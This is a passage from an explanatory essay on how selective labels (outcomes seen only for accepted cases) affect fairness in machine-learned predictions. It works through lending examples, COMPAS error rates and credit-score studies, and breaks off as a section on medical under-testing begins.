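Kilbertus and colleagues offer a formal result of their own on learning from accepted cases. The lender starts with a deterministic rule, one that always gives the same answer to the same kind of applicant, and looks for a better rule by maximising utility on the loans it has made. In the notation used here, Proposition 1 supposes that some set V of feature combinations, with positive probability among applicants, satisfies

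P(Y = 1 | V) ≥ c and Q(Y = 1 | V) < c.

Applicants in V are worth accepting but look unprofitable in the records. Therefore, at least one rule that maximises utility on the accepted cases has lower utility over all applicants than the optimal rule.

The proof uses the fact that people whom the old policy rejected are not in the records, so a rule's treatment of them does not affect its measured utility. Any rule that maximises measured utility therefore still does so if it is changed to reject all of them. If some of them were worth accepting, the changed rule misses the profit from accepting them.

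When selection depends only on recorded features, applicants with the same features repay at the same rate under P and Q, provided some of them are accepted, so their rate cannot be above c under one and below c under the other. The premise therefore requires that V either contains no accepted cases or pools applicants with different features. If V contains no accepted cases, Q(Y = 1 | V) is zero divided by zero, and the inequality has meaning only by convention. For an example of pooling, suppose the lender needs a repayment rate of c = 0.6 and accepts everyone except low-scoring members of B. If V is all low scorers, the premise holds when they repay at 0.629 overall but the accepted ones, all from A, repay at 0.5.

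The published proof does not quite cover this pooled case. Two of its inferences are that the old policy rejected everyone in V and that the optimal rule accepts everyone in V, and both are false for the low scorers in A. The conclusion still holds, at least without a fairness penalty. If the repayment rate is at least c in V as a whole but below c among those accepted, it must be above c among those rejected, so the old policy rejected some people it should have accepted.

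The phrase "at least one" is a larger limitation of the proposition. In this example, a rule that accepts low-scoring members of B and a rule that rejects them have exactly the same measured utility, but the first is optimal and earns 30 more over all applicants. Kilbertus and colleagues introduce the proposition as showing that learning from the accepted cases "leads to a suboptimal deterministic threshold rule", but they prove only that the accepted cases can fail to distinguish a good rule from a bad one. Which rule a lender learns depends on how its model extrapolates.

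### A simulation with credit scores

Kilbertus and colleagues also ran a simulation in which extrapolation goes badly. They used published distributions of FICO scores, the standard American credit scores, for a population of 80% white and 20% black applicants. A hypothetical bank knows each applicant's score, from 300 to 820, but not how scores relate to repayment, and it needs 70% of its loans repaid. It starts cautiously, lending only to applicants who score above a collection threshold. It fits a logistic regression on the score alone to the outcomes of those loans, then lends to anyone whose predicted repayment probability exceeds 0.7.

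The simulation repeated this for collection thresholds from 500 to 800, with 10,000 sampled scores each time, and tested each rule on a million new applicants. Lenient thresholds could lead to nearly optimal decisions. From 650 upwards, the decisions were "essentially useless". They still satisfied demographic parity (equal acceptance rates for the two groups), probably because the rules accepted almost everybody.

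Repayment rises with the score, so a bank only needs to find the score at which repayment crosses 70%. With data from both sides of that score, it can do this by fitting almost any sensible curve. But if it lent only well above that score, the crossing lies outside the data and its estimate depends on the slope of the fitted curve, which is why a bank that has seen only good borrowers can end up accepting almost everybody.

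That slope is hard to learn from high scores alone. In a logistic model, each loan contributes information about the slope roughly in proportion to p(1 − p) times the squared distance of its score from the average score. Suppose a bank sees scores spread over 100 points rather than 500, with repayment near 95% rather than 70%. The narrower spread cuts the information per loan by a factor of 25, and the scarcity of defaults by a further factor of about 4.4, so the bank would need about 110 times as many loans to estimate the slope equally well. The regression in the simulation also had an L2 penalty, which pulls slopes towards zero when the data contain little information about them. If the fitted curve is too flat, it stays above 0.7 at scores far below the point where it should have crossed that value.

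More data would fix that problem, but it would not correct a model that assumes the wrong shape for the repayment curve. Suppose borrowers repay with probability 0.96 at a score of 750, 0.94 at 700 and only 0.40 at 500. The logistic curve through the two upper points gives 0.74 at 500, so the bank would lend to people with that score, most of whom would default. The extrapolation would be correct if the true curve were logistic.

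Kilbertus and colleagues chose the large sample to show that a shortage of data did not cause the failure. A single sample size can't establish that, and the simulation does not separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the wrong shape. The simulation does show that an ordinary method can fail badly without overlap, even with thousands of cases.

They draw a stronger conclusion from Proposition 1, that it "does not matter how low we set the initial threshold", because a hard cut-off always leaves some applicants untested. Their own lenient thresholds are evidence against this. A cut-off below the break-even score for lending rejects nobody worth accepting, so the proposition's premise does not hold. In practice, though, a bank starting out does not know that score.

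## Why would the extra error fall on a minority group?

A lender's accepted cases can misrepresent its applicants without particularly harming a minority. Kilbertus and colleagues suggest that the harm does fall on minorities, but their formula for the accepted cases has no term for minorities, so the suggestion needs a further step in the argument. It also needs a definition of "minority", which may mean a group with few members or a group that the lender turns down more often than others. Small size and frequent rejection both lower a group's weight in the training data, but they affect its error differently.

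### What ERM minimises, group by group

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, start from the fact that the risk over a population is a weighted average of the risks in its groups, where each weight is the group's share of the population, γ. The same holds for accepted cases, with different weights. Let a_g be the acceptance rate in group g and a the overall acceptance rate. By Bayes' rule, group g makes up a fraction γ_g·a_g/a of accepted cases, so as loans accumulate the training objective approaches

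R_Q(f) = Σ (γ_g · a_g / a) · R_Q,g(f),

where R_Q,g is the average loss among accepted members of group g. In the running example, A's weight is 0.8 × 0.875/0.765, or 0.915, and B's is 0.2 × 0.325/0.765, or 0.085. With outcomes for every applicant, the weights would be 0.8 and 0.2.

The loss inside each term changes too. Three quarters of the applicants from B have low scores, but 50 of the 65 the lender accepts have high scores. B's term in the objective therefore mostly measures loss on its high scorers.

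In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) argue that minority groups tend to suffer higher loss because they contribute less to the training objective. One of their examples is speech recognition for non-native speakers. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that each group's part of the gradient, which determines how training adjusts a model's parameters, is weighted by the group's share of the training cases. In their data from computer-marked science tests, high-scoring answers by students still learning English made up less than 1% of all answers, so they had almost no influence on what the model counted as a high-scoring answer.

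However, a low weight harms a group only if the groups need different predictions and the model can't give them. If one predictor is best for both groups, it minimises the weighted sum whatever the weights are.

### A shared prediction moves towards the better-represented group

Lenders in the United States often have to use a single model for all groups. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lending decisions based on race or sex, and lawyers commonly read it as ruling out separate models for separate groups (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025, *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*).

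In the running example, a group-blind predictor learns the average repayment rate of the low scorers in its training data. If B's share of these low scorers is w, that average is 0.5(1 − w) + 0.8w. This is 0.3(1 − w) too low for B and 0.3w too high for A, so as w falls, the error grows for B and shrinks for A.

The deployed policy lowers w from 0.43 to 0.13, which lowers the prediction for low scorers from 0.629 with full data to 0.539. High scorers repay at a rate of 0.9 in both groups, so the prediction for them is correct with either dataset. The mean squared gap between predicted and true repayment probability rises from 0.022 to 0.051 in group B and falls from 0.0041 to 0.0004 in group A, the majority. Over all applicants it rises from 0.0077 to 0.0105, so the policy's data makes the predictor less accurate overall.

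Group B already had higher error with full data, and only the increase is due to the policy. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) offers a way to separate the causes by dividing each group's expected loss into noise, which no predictor using the same features could remove; bias, the gap between the best possible predictor and the one that training typically produces; and variance, the effect of which training set happened to be drawn.

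With unlimited data there is no variance, and the policy-trained predictor has a squared loss of 0.1935 in B and 0.1304 in A. Noise accounts for 0.0125 of the 0.0632 difference, because outcomes in B are slightly harder to predict. Another 0.0179 comes from using one predictor for both groups and would remain with full data. The remaining 0.0328, about half the difference, comes from the policy's biased data collection.

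Even that fraction depends on how error is measured. At the lender's cut-off of 0.7, the group-blind predictor refuses all low scorers whichever data it was trained on. It refuses 73% of the people in B who would have repaid and 16% of those in A, and none of this gap comes from the policy's data. At a cut-off of 0.6, the predictor refuses low scorers only if it was trained on the policy's data, so that data accounts for the entire gap.

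The squared gap also does not show the direction of the error. A lender might estimate each group's repayment rate by filling in the missing outcomes with predictions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that the resulting estimate is off by the group's rejection rate times the average prediction error on its rejected members. This error is 0.675 × (−0.261), or −0.176, for B and +0.005 for A. In truth, 82.5% of B and 80% of A would repay, but the lender would estimate about 65% and 80.5%, and so wrongly judge B to be much less creditworthy than A.

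### Few members or harsh treatment?

Group size and treatment both affect w, but the policy doesn't necessarily harm a small group. If the lender accepted low scorers from both groups at the same rate, the prediction would stay at 0.629. B would still have more error than A because it is smaller, but the policy would cause none of that error.

Treating a group harshly, by contrast, adds error even when the group isn't small. Suppose both groups had 200 low scorers, and the lender accepted half of those in A and a tenth of those in B. The learned prediction would fall from 0.65 to 0.55, which would increase its distance from the truth for B from 0.15 to 0.25 and reduce it for A from 0.15 to 0.05.

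With a shared predictor, the deployed policy adds little error for a very small minority, because even full data would fit the predictor almost entirely to A. If B made up only 5% of low scorers, the prediction for them would already be 0.285 from the truth with full data, and the deployed acceptance rates would raise this only to 0.297. At these acceptance rates, the policy adds most to B's squared error when B is about half of the low scorers. The shared-predictor argument is therefore weakest as an explanation for extra error in the smallest minorities, although those groups have the largest errors in this example.

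### Too few cases for an estimate of its own

A lender that is allowed to use group membership can estimate the repayment rate of group B's low scorers separately. Group A's records then no longer distort the estimate, but it is based on few loans. The standard error of an observed repayment rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true repayment rate and n is the number of loans. For p = 0.8, the standard error is 0.033 with 150 loans and 0.103 with 15.

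With 15 loans, there is a 16% chance that ten or fewer borrowers repay. The observed rate would then fall below the 0.7 that the lender needs, and the lender would refuse good customers. With 150 loans, the chance of this mistake is about 0.1%. The policy also raises the standard error for A's low scorers from 0.035 to 0.050, because it rejects half of them. Unlike with a shared predictor, A does not benefit from B's larger error.

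Here, a group's size matters in its own right. Accepting a tenth of applicants leaves 15 cases from a group of 150 but 1,000 from a group of 10,000, where the standard error is only 0.013. This error also shrinks as the lender makes more loans at the same rates, but the shared predictor's error doesn't.

Between fully separate and fully shared predictors there are many intermediate cases. Rolf and colleagues describe them with a formula for the risk in group g:

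σ²/n_gᵖ + τ²/n^q + δ.

Here n_g is the number of training cases from the group and n is the total number of training cases. The constants σ, τ and δ may differ between groups, while p and q are exponents that set how quickly error falls as data is added. If each group has its own model, τ = 0, because only the group's own cases reduce its error. If group membership is irrelevant to prediction and the model takes that into account, σ = 0, and each case reduces the error equally, whichever group it comes from. A linear model with shared slopes but a separate intercept for each group lies between these two extremes. All cases help to estimate the slopes, but only a group's own cases help to estimate its intercept, which adds an error proportional to 1/n_g.

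Including few cases from a small group can raise the overall risk for the whole population. If two groups differ only in size and σ is above zero, the sample with the lowest overall risk over-represents the smaller group, because extra cases help most where there are few. For p = 1, each group's share of the sample should be proportional to the square root of its share of the population. A group with 20% of the population should then supply a third of the cases, whereas B supplies 8.5%. However, the formula assumes that each group's cases are drawn at random from that group, and accepted applicants are not a random sample.

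Rolf and colleagues fitted a version of the formula to five datasets and found quite different patterns. For pictures of animals and vehicles, performance on each group depended almost entirely on the number of pictures from that group. For book reviews, it depended on both the number of reviews from the group and the total number of reviews. For images of skin lesions, cases from patients aged 55 and over improved performance on younger patients, but cases from younger patients did little for performance on older ones. The fitted constants were unstable, and Rolf and colleagues warn against reading much into their exact values.

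They also found that giving a model the group as an input can hurt groups with very few cases, probably because the model then has to learn something about each group from a handful of examples. The lender would still do better with separate estimates. For B's low scorers, a separate estimate from 15 loans has an expected squared error of 0.011, compared with 0.070 for the group-blind estimate. With the same numbers of loans, pooling would be better only if low scorers' repayment rates in the two groups were within about 13 percentage points of each other, and the actual difference is 30 points.

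### Kinds of applicant the lender never accepts

If the lender stops accepting B's low scorers, the shared prediction falls to A's rate of 0.5, so B's mean squared gap reaches 0.0675 and A's is zero.

A lender can also leave a kind of applicant out of its records while applying the same rule to every group. Suppose low scorers make up 75% of group B but only 25% of group A, and the lender accepts every high scorer and no low scorers. It then has no examples of low scorers to learn from. If its model extrapolates badly to them, by the same amount in each group, this adds three times as much to B's average error as to A's. The group with a larger share of its members below the cut-off is affected more, and that need not be the smaller group.

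Leaving a group out of the training data entirely can also be harmless. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image and text models, which means training existing models further on new data. They kept the size of the new training set fixed and varied one subgroup's share of it from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. A model that reads chest X-rays was equally accurate on older patients whether the new data included only such patients or none. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on any images from that source.

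Sensitivity to the subgroups' shares of the data correlated with how far apart the subgroups lay in the model's internal representation of the cases. For models in which fine-tuning changes only the last layer, Alloula and colleagues prove that if the groups' representations are similar within each outcome, changing their shares can have only a small effect on the difference in accuracy. Some common explanations did not consistently predict which groups would suffer: scarcity in the earlier training data, poor initial performance, and unbalanced outcomes.

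The lending arithmetic is consistent with this result, since losing B's records adds error only because B's low scorers differ from A's. But the original models in the experiment had already trained on a random sample of the full dataset, which included the subgroups that the later data left out. Many lenders have no such sample because they have always refused some kinds of applicant.

### Unequal samples need not do unequal harm

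Fallah and colleagues show that when two groups share a predictor, the group with fewer training cases does not necessarily bear more of the error that comes from limited data. In their model, the two groups' outcomes follow different linear relations, but one linear predictor has to serve both. A planner chooses how much weight to give each group's error, and those weights determine β∗, the predictor the planner would use with unlimited data. With limited data, the planner gets an estimate, β̂. Fallah and colleagues examine how much the difference between β̂ and β∗ raises each group's expected squared loss.

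Suppose the planner already knows the covariance matrix Σ_g of each group's features. (Fallah and colleagues use the term for the average of XXᵀ, so it reflects the level of the features as well as their spread.) The estimator that is best in the worst case is then right on average, and the expected increase in group g's loss is

Tr(Σ_g · M), where M = E[(β̂ − β∗)(β̂ − β∗)ᵀ].

The sample sizes and the noise in the outcomes affect only M, which is the same for both groups because they share one predictor. If the groups have the same covariance matrix, their expected losses rise by the same amount, even if one supplied fifty cases and the other a thousand. If the matrices differ, the same error in β̂ can raise one group's expected loss more. In the lending example, an error in the low-score prediction adds three times as much to B's expected loss as to A's, because low scores are three times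 as common in B. Collecting equal numbers of loans from the two groups would not change this ratio.

Fallah and colleagues' result covers the error in estimating the target, not the error built into the target. They assume that each group's cases are random draws from the group, and that the planner chooses the groups' weights separately from the sample sizes, whereas in ordinary ERM each group's weight is its share of the training cases. When the deployed policy reduces the number of low scorers from B in the data, the target moves from 0.629 to 0.539, which accounts for B's extra error with unlimited data. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the lender's policy as a cause of B's extra error, but it does mean that a small sample from B is not enough to show that B bears more of the estimation error.

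The equality also holds only on average over possible samples, so in any particular sample one group may gain while the other loses. If the planner must also estimate the covariance matrices, another term can raise one group's expected loss and lower the other's. The increase and decrease cancel in the planner's weighted total, so a small overall loss can hide a larger shift between the groups.

### When the pattern disappears or reverses

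With a separate predictor for each group and ample data on every kind of applicant, the error from the policy goes to zero in both groups. It also disappears from a shared predictor if the recorded features relate to the outcome in the same way in both groups. If low scorers in A and B repaid at the same rate, any mix of them would give the right prediction.

That condition has to hold for the features as the lender measures them. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) considers a straight line fitted to noisy measurements of a feature. The noise flattens the line, which then has the largest errors for groups whose average is far from the population average. The population average is closer to the majority's average, so the line tends to be less biased for the majority, even if the true relation is the same for everyone. Selection that removes more of the minority would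 move the training data's average even closer to the majority's.

The effect also disappears when acceptance rates are similar across groups among applicants with the same recorded features. If the lender accepts all high scorers and a tenth of low scorers, regardless of group, B's share of accepted cases falls to 9.5%, less than half its share of applicants, but the prediction for low scorers is still 0.629. B's low weight in the overall objective does no harm here because the predictor makes a separate estimate for each score. With a cruder predictor, such as one repayment rate for everybody, the estimate would still rise from 0.805 to 0.886.

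The table shows what the group-blind predictor would learn with unlimited data under different policies. All of them accept every high scorer.

| Low scorers accepted | Prediction for low scorers | Mean squared gap in A | Mean squared gap in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in both groups | 0.629 | 0.0041 | 0.0220 |
| A tenth in both groups | 0.629 | 0.0041 | 0.0220 |
| Half in A, a tenth in B (deployed) | 0.539 | 0.0004 | 0.0510 |
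| Half in A, none in B | 0.500 | 0 | 0.0675 |
| A tenth in A, half in B | 0.737 | 0.0140 | 0.0030 |
| None in A, all in B (optimal) | 0.800 | 0.0225 | 0 |

If the policy is laxer towards B's low scorers than towards A's, the pattern reverses and the extra error falls on the majority. These figures assume that the lender decides on recorded features alone. Rambachan and Roth showed that when officers act on unrecorded information, harsher treatment can instead make a group look better than it is.

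The last row gives another reason why optimality is the wrong condition. The optimal policy produces the largest error for the majority and none for the minority. Whether a policy's records disadvantage B depends on how the policy treats B's applicants compared with similar applicants from A, and a profitable policy can err in either direction.

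## Do the documented error gaps come from biased data collection?

A documented error gap supports the link Kilbertus and colleagues suggested if the minority's error really is larger, an earlier decision hid some of the outcomes, and filling in those outcomes would shrink the gap. None of the cases below meets all three conditions. Credit scoring comes closest to a test of the link, and the results there mostly point to other causes.

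### COMPAS and its two kinds of error

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method of the investigation that Kilbertus and colleagues cite. The reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. They matched these people to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They counted defendants as reoffenders if they were arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some other minor offences. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Dropping people with less than two years of records left 7,214 defendants. The table gives the results for the two largest groups, including some figures calculated from ProPublica's counts.

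| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positives: scored 5 or more, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negatives: scored below 5, among those who did | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those who scored 5 or more | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Correct predictions overall | 63.8% | 67.0% |

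The two groups differ far more in the kind of error than in the amount. False alarms were nearly twice as common for black defendants, and missed reoffenders were much more common among white defendants. Overall accuracy was about three points lower for black defendants, which is not a large gap but is more than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. In ProPublica's analysis, the riskier of two defendants had the higher risk category 62.3% of the time for black defendants and 62.5% for white defendants. ProPublica's own article, *Machine Bias*, said that COMPAS made mistakes with both groups "at roughly the same rate".

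A separate COMPAS score for violent crime fits the claim better. By ProPublica's counts, its predictions were correct for 62% of black defendants and 78% of white defendants. But most of the errors were false positives for a rare outcome. Rating everybody as low risk would have been correct for 86% of black defendants and 91% of white defendants, so the first two figures depend heavily on the cutoff the reporters chose between low and higher risk.

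Much of the difference in false positives follows from arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of flagged people who reoffend, and m the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. Then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) · (1 − v)/v · (1 − m).

Suppose v and m had been the same for black defendants as they were for white ones. The higher reoffending rate alone would still have given black defendants a false positive rate of 38%, compared with 23.5% for white defendants. Chen and colleagues cite the general result, which is due to Alexandra Chouldechova. If a score is calibrated, so that the same score goes with the same outcome rate in every group, it can't also equalise several error rates unless it is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. (A base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome.)

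According to ProPublica, Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, similarly argued that the score was unbiased because it correctly sorted black and white defendants at about the same rate. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found that a processing error in ProPublica's data had left too many reoffenders in the two-year sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also distorted the share of flagged people who reoffended, but barely changed the false positive rate, the false negative rate or overall accuracy.

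ProPublica audited the predictions of Northpointe's score, not its training data, so its figures can't show whether past detention decisions left the score's developers without outcomes for some defendants. Northpointe derives the score from 137 questions, which are answered by defendants or filled in from their criminal records, and ProPublica reported that the company does not disclose the calculation.

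The audit's findings fit this explanation poorly, so COMPAS gives the link almost no support. Black defendants made up 51% of the sample, so they were not a numerical minority in Broward County. They also reoffended more than white defendants in every risk category. If detention had kept many black defendants out of the training data, a shared predictor would have leaned towards the lower reoffending rates of white defendants. That could explain why black defendants reoffended more at a given score, but it would also have led to fewer false alarms about them.

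### What else could cause a gap?

Small samples make predictions for a group unstable. The recorded features may also be less informative about one group than about another. Outcomes are harder to predict when they are close to evenly split, so groups with different base rates can have different error rates even when nothing is wrong with the data. The recorded outcome may also be wrong. The COMPAS data count an arrest as reoffending, and arrests depend on the police as well as on the defendant.

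The split into noise, bias and variance from Chen and colleagues helps to sort these causes. Take squared loss and a person with given features. Let y* be the best possible prediction for that person, ŷ the prediction from one particular training set, and ȳ the average prediction over all the training sets that chance might have produced. Then

E[(ŷ − Y)²] = E[(y* − Y)²] + (y* − ȳ)² + E[(ŷ − ȳ)²].

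The terms on the right are noise, bias and variance. "Bias" here is a statistical term and does not mean prejudice. Averaging each term over a group's members gives the group's noise, bias and variance, and the gap in error between two groups is the sum of the differences in these three terms. The split is less simple for yes-or-no predictions. Where the typical prediction is wrong, variance lowers the error, because some training sets may happen to produce the right answer.

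Having too few cases increases variance, and using a model too rigid to fit both groups increases bias. Uninformative features and evenly split outcomes increase noise. Mislabelled outcomes don't fit neatly into any of these three terms, because the decomposition treats the recorded outcome as the truth. Chen and colleagues explicitly leave historical bias in labels and the origin of the data outside their analysis.

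A deployed policy can add variance by leaving few cases from a group in the training data. It can add bias by shifting what a shared predictor learns, or by forcing the model to extrapolate to people whom the policy always rejects. It can't change the noise for a given set of recorded features, because it doesn't alter the chance that someone with those features repays. If a gap consists mostly of noise, missing outcomes are not its main cause.

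Finding that out is difficult because noise and bias both depend on y*, which nobody knows. A researcher can estimate variance by retraining the model on resampled data, but *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes that experiments often can't estimate noise or bias directly. Chen and colleagues suggest a partial solution. When two models are compared on the same people, the noise is the same for both and cancels, so the comparison reveals differences in bias. Training several models on the same data and checking whether the gap changes is therefore informative, and researchers have done this for credit.

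### Gaps where no decision hides the outcome

Error gaps also appear in data without selective labels. Chen and colleagues predicted which intensive-care patients would die, using clinical notes on 25,879 adults at a Boston hospital. The hospital recorded who died, whatever its doctors decided. Error still differed between ethnic groups, and larger groups did not always have lower error. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, though they made up 3.4% of the sample and white patients 71%. Black and Hispanic patients had very different error rates despite similar death rates (10.9% and 10.3%), so base rates do not explain that gap either. Among cancer patients, error ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 across the groups.

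In two other datasets, more data helped. A model that used census records to predict whether people earned over $50,000 missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in missed high earners by 40%, and Chen and colleagues estimated that a gap of about four points would remain with unlimited data. Overall error was higher for men, apparently because their incomes were harder to predict from the recorded features. For book reviews, the squared error in predicted ratings was 0.358 for female authors and 0.224 for male authors, and the researchers judged that collecting more reviews for the under-represented gender might eliminate the difference.

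Face and speech recognition belong with these cases, because people can label a photograph or transcribe a recording regardless of who is in it. If a speech recogniser works badly for non-native speakers, the example Hashimoto and colleagues used, the developer may well have collected too few of their recordings. That is biased data collection in the everyday sense, but no earlier decision made the missing labels unavailable. The developer can get them by recording more people, whereas a lender can get its missing outcomes only by lending to people it would rather refuse.

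### Noisier credit scores

Credit is the best place to look for the link because lenders can't observe whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid, and credit files let researchers recover some of those missing outcomes. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) combined the anonymised credit records of 50 million Americans with data on mortgages, property and demographics. They tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, on mortgage applicants. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a worse score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for applicants in the bottom quarter of the income distribution.

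Blattner and Nelson used other debts to measure default among rejected mortgage applicants, who usually still have a credit card or a car loan. More than 90% of all applicants had at least one loan on file. An applicant counted as a defaulter if any card, car loan or home-equity line fell 90 days behind within two years. Among approved applicants, this measure was highly correlated with default on the mortgage itself. The AUC gaps tended to be smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants, so a study that dropped the rejected ones would have understated the gaps.

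They then asked whether the gap came from a badly fitted model or from uninformative data. To test the first possibility, they trained their own models on 364,979 mortgage applicants, of whom 23% belonged to minorities. The models ranged from a logistic regression with 35 variables to machine-learning models with 219, and they predicted about as well as VantageScore. Giving each group its own model or reweighting the data so that both groups counted equally made almost no difference to the gap.

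This result counts against the shared-predictor explanation. In the running example, a group-blind predictor gives group B's low scorers a repayment probability of 0.539 instead of 0.8, and separate models would correct this error. If something similar were happening to minority mortgage applicants, separate models should have narrowed their gap too. The gap also remained even though the training data included outcomes, taken from other loans, for most of the people whom mortgage lenders had refused.

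The content of the files did matter. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with ten to fourteen, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. The score was also less informative for applicants with a past severe default, with an AUC of 0.72 compared with 0.82 for those with clean files. Such defaults were also about twice as common among minority applicants. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types of file by thickness, default history and whether the file included a mortgage. Differences in the mix of file types accounted for 46% of the gap for minority applicants and 53% of the gap for low-income applicants.

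So "thin files" is shorthand for a broader finding about what credit files contain, and that finding accounts for only about half of the gap. The other half was concentrated among people with clean files, and adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit bureaus often lack, did not reduce it. Blattner and Nelson attribute this half to defaults that are inherently harder to predict, perhaps because minority and low-income workers have less stable incomes. Their evidence is only suggestive, and they say that other data, such as bank-account records, might close some of the gap.

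To estimate the effect of better information, they modelled a lender that sees a credit score and some other signals. In that model, the noise in the score had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Making the score equally precise for both groups raised minority approvals by eight percentage points, which closed about half the difference in approval rates. Nearly half of the increase came from fewer refusals of creditworthy applicants. Equal precision did not halve the disparity for low-income applicants, whose approval rate rose by only 0.8 points. The model also estimates the effect of noise on borrowers and does not identify its cause.

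Blattner and Nelson's model includes the default rate of borrowers whom lenders only just accept, which helps show whether lenders treat minorities more harshly. American regulators periodically examine how well banks serve poorer neighbourhoods, and banks lend more shortly before an exam. Blattner and Nelson used the extra loans to estimate this marginal default rate at 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. Lenders thus seem to have applied about the same standard to both groups. In the running example, by contrast, the low-scoring members of B whom the lender refuses would repay 80% of the time, and those of A only 50%. The estimates don't rule out harsher treatment by particular lenders, but they give no sign that mortgage lending as a whole resembles the example's deployed policy.

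### Would a better model close the gap?

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, disagree with Blattner and Nelson about how much a better model can narrow the error gap. They used records for one million households from another credit bureau, Experian, and trained a combination of a neural network and boosted decision trees to predict whether a person would fall 90 days behind on any debt within two years. A conventional score had an AUC of 0.802 for minority consumers and 0.864 for others. Their model had AUCs of 0.881 and 0.910, which reduced the gap from 0.062 to 0.029.

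They attribute the improvement to better use of poor files. If minority consumers had the same mix of thick and thin files as everyone else, the conventional score's AUC for them would rise by 0.019, but the AUC of the paper's model would rise by only 0.004. On this account, some of the accuracy the conventional score loses on thin files is avoidable.

Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Blattner and Nelson's models were only about as accurate as the commercial score, while Albanesi and Vamossy's model was clearly more accurate than the commercial score they tested. Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants, while Albanesi and Vamossy studied everyone with a credit file. Albanesi and Vamossy also lacked individual data on race for their main sample and counted people as minority if they lived in ZIP codes where most residents were Black or Hispanic.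 Under their model, minority borrowers gained about one percentile in the risk ranking in the main sample, but lost about one in a smaller sample of mortgage borrowers with recorded race.

Neither side's result supports a link between the error gaps and selective labels. Albanesi and Vamossy trained on credit files that past lending decisions had already shaped. The gap in their study halved even though they did nothing to recover the missing outcomes of applicants whom lenders had refused.

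Both studies leave out people with no usable credit file. Albanesi and Vamossy cite an official estimate that 11% of American consumers have no credit score, and that these consumers are disproportionately young, poor or from minorities. When someone has no loans, researchers can't use repayment of other debts in place of the missing outcome. If selective labels seriously harm credit scoring, they may well do so for these people, and existing measures of accuracy would miss it.

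### Are thin files a product of past refusals?

When a lender refuses an applicant, it doesn't learn whether they would have repaid, and the applicant has less of a credit record the next time they apply. In the running example, the policy leaves 100 of A's 800 applicants and 135 of B's 200 without a loan. If no one else lends to them, 12.5% of A's applicants and 67.5% of B's will next apply with no new repayments on their record.

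This would increase noise. Suppose, as before, that half of B's low scorers would repay at a rate of 0.95 and half at 0.65, and that a year's repayment record would show which half a borrower belonged to. The average noise in squared loss for these applicants would be 0.1375 with that record and 0.16 without it, when the best available prediction for all of them is 0.8.

Blattner and Nelson call this possibility "credit score hysteresis", meaning that poor access to credit today leads to uninformative files, which lead to poor access later. This process differs from the one Kilbertus and colleagues described. ERM could be consistent here and find the best predictor for everyone, but that predictor would still perform worse for people with thin files. Recovering the outcomes of past refusals wouldn't help unless the lender also learned something new about each applicant.

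Blattner and Nelson suggest hysteresis as a possible explanation but do not test it. A test would need to compare the later credit files of similar applicants, some accepted by lenders and others refused. Thin files also have other causes. Young adults have had little time to borrow, and immigrants to the United States usually arrive with a blank report because American credit bureaus can't see their credit history abroad.

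Newer population-wide data suggest that early differences in credit scores arise largely among people whom lenders had accepted, rather than from refusals. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit-bureau records to census data and found large differences in scores by race, class and home town. These emerge by age 25 and persist through life. The main driver is missed payments in young adulthood, and people generally have to obtain credit before they can fall behind on it.

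Refusals may then widen it. *Credit Access in the United States* (Hendren, Bakker and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the same project, which covered more than 25 million people, links lower scores to lower credit limits, higher interest rates and more use of expensive lenders. Someone who misses payments at 22 may therefore spend years with few chances to build a better record, which makes hysteresis plausible. The summary also reports that credit scores understate differences in repayment, because Black borrowers fall behind more often than white borrowers with the same score. This inaccuracy makes Black borrowers look safer as a group than they are, and the finding does not show that past refusals caused it.

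On the evidence so far, credit scores are less accurate for minorities, and lenders' refusals leave some repayment outcomes unobserved. But the accuracy gap remained where researchers filled in most of the missing outcomes. The evidence from credit gives little support to the idea that missing outcomes bias the model, and some indirect support to the idea that past refusals leave it with less informative features.

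### Patients whom nobody tested

In medicine, the decision that reveals an outcome is often the decision to test, and researchers often treat untested patients as healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study what happens when doctors also test some groups less than others, a problem they call disparate censorship. Their example is heart disease, for which doctors under-test women.

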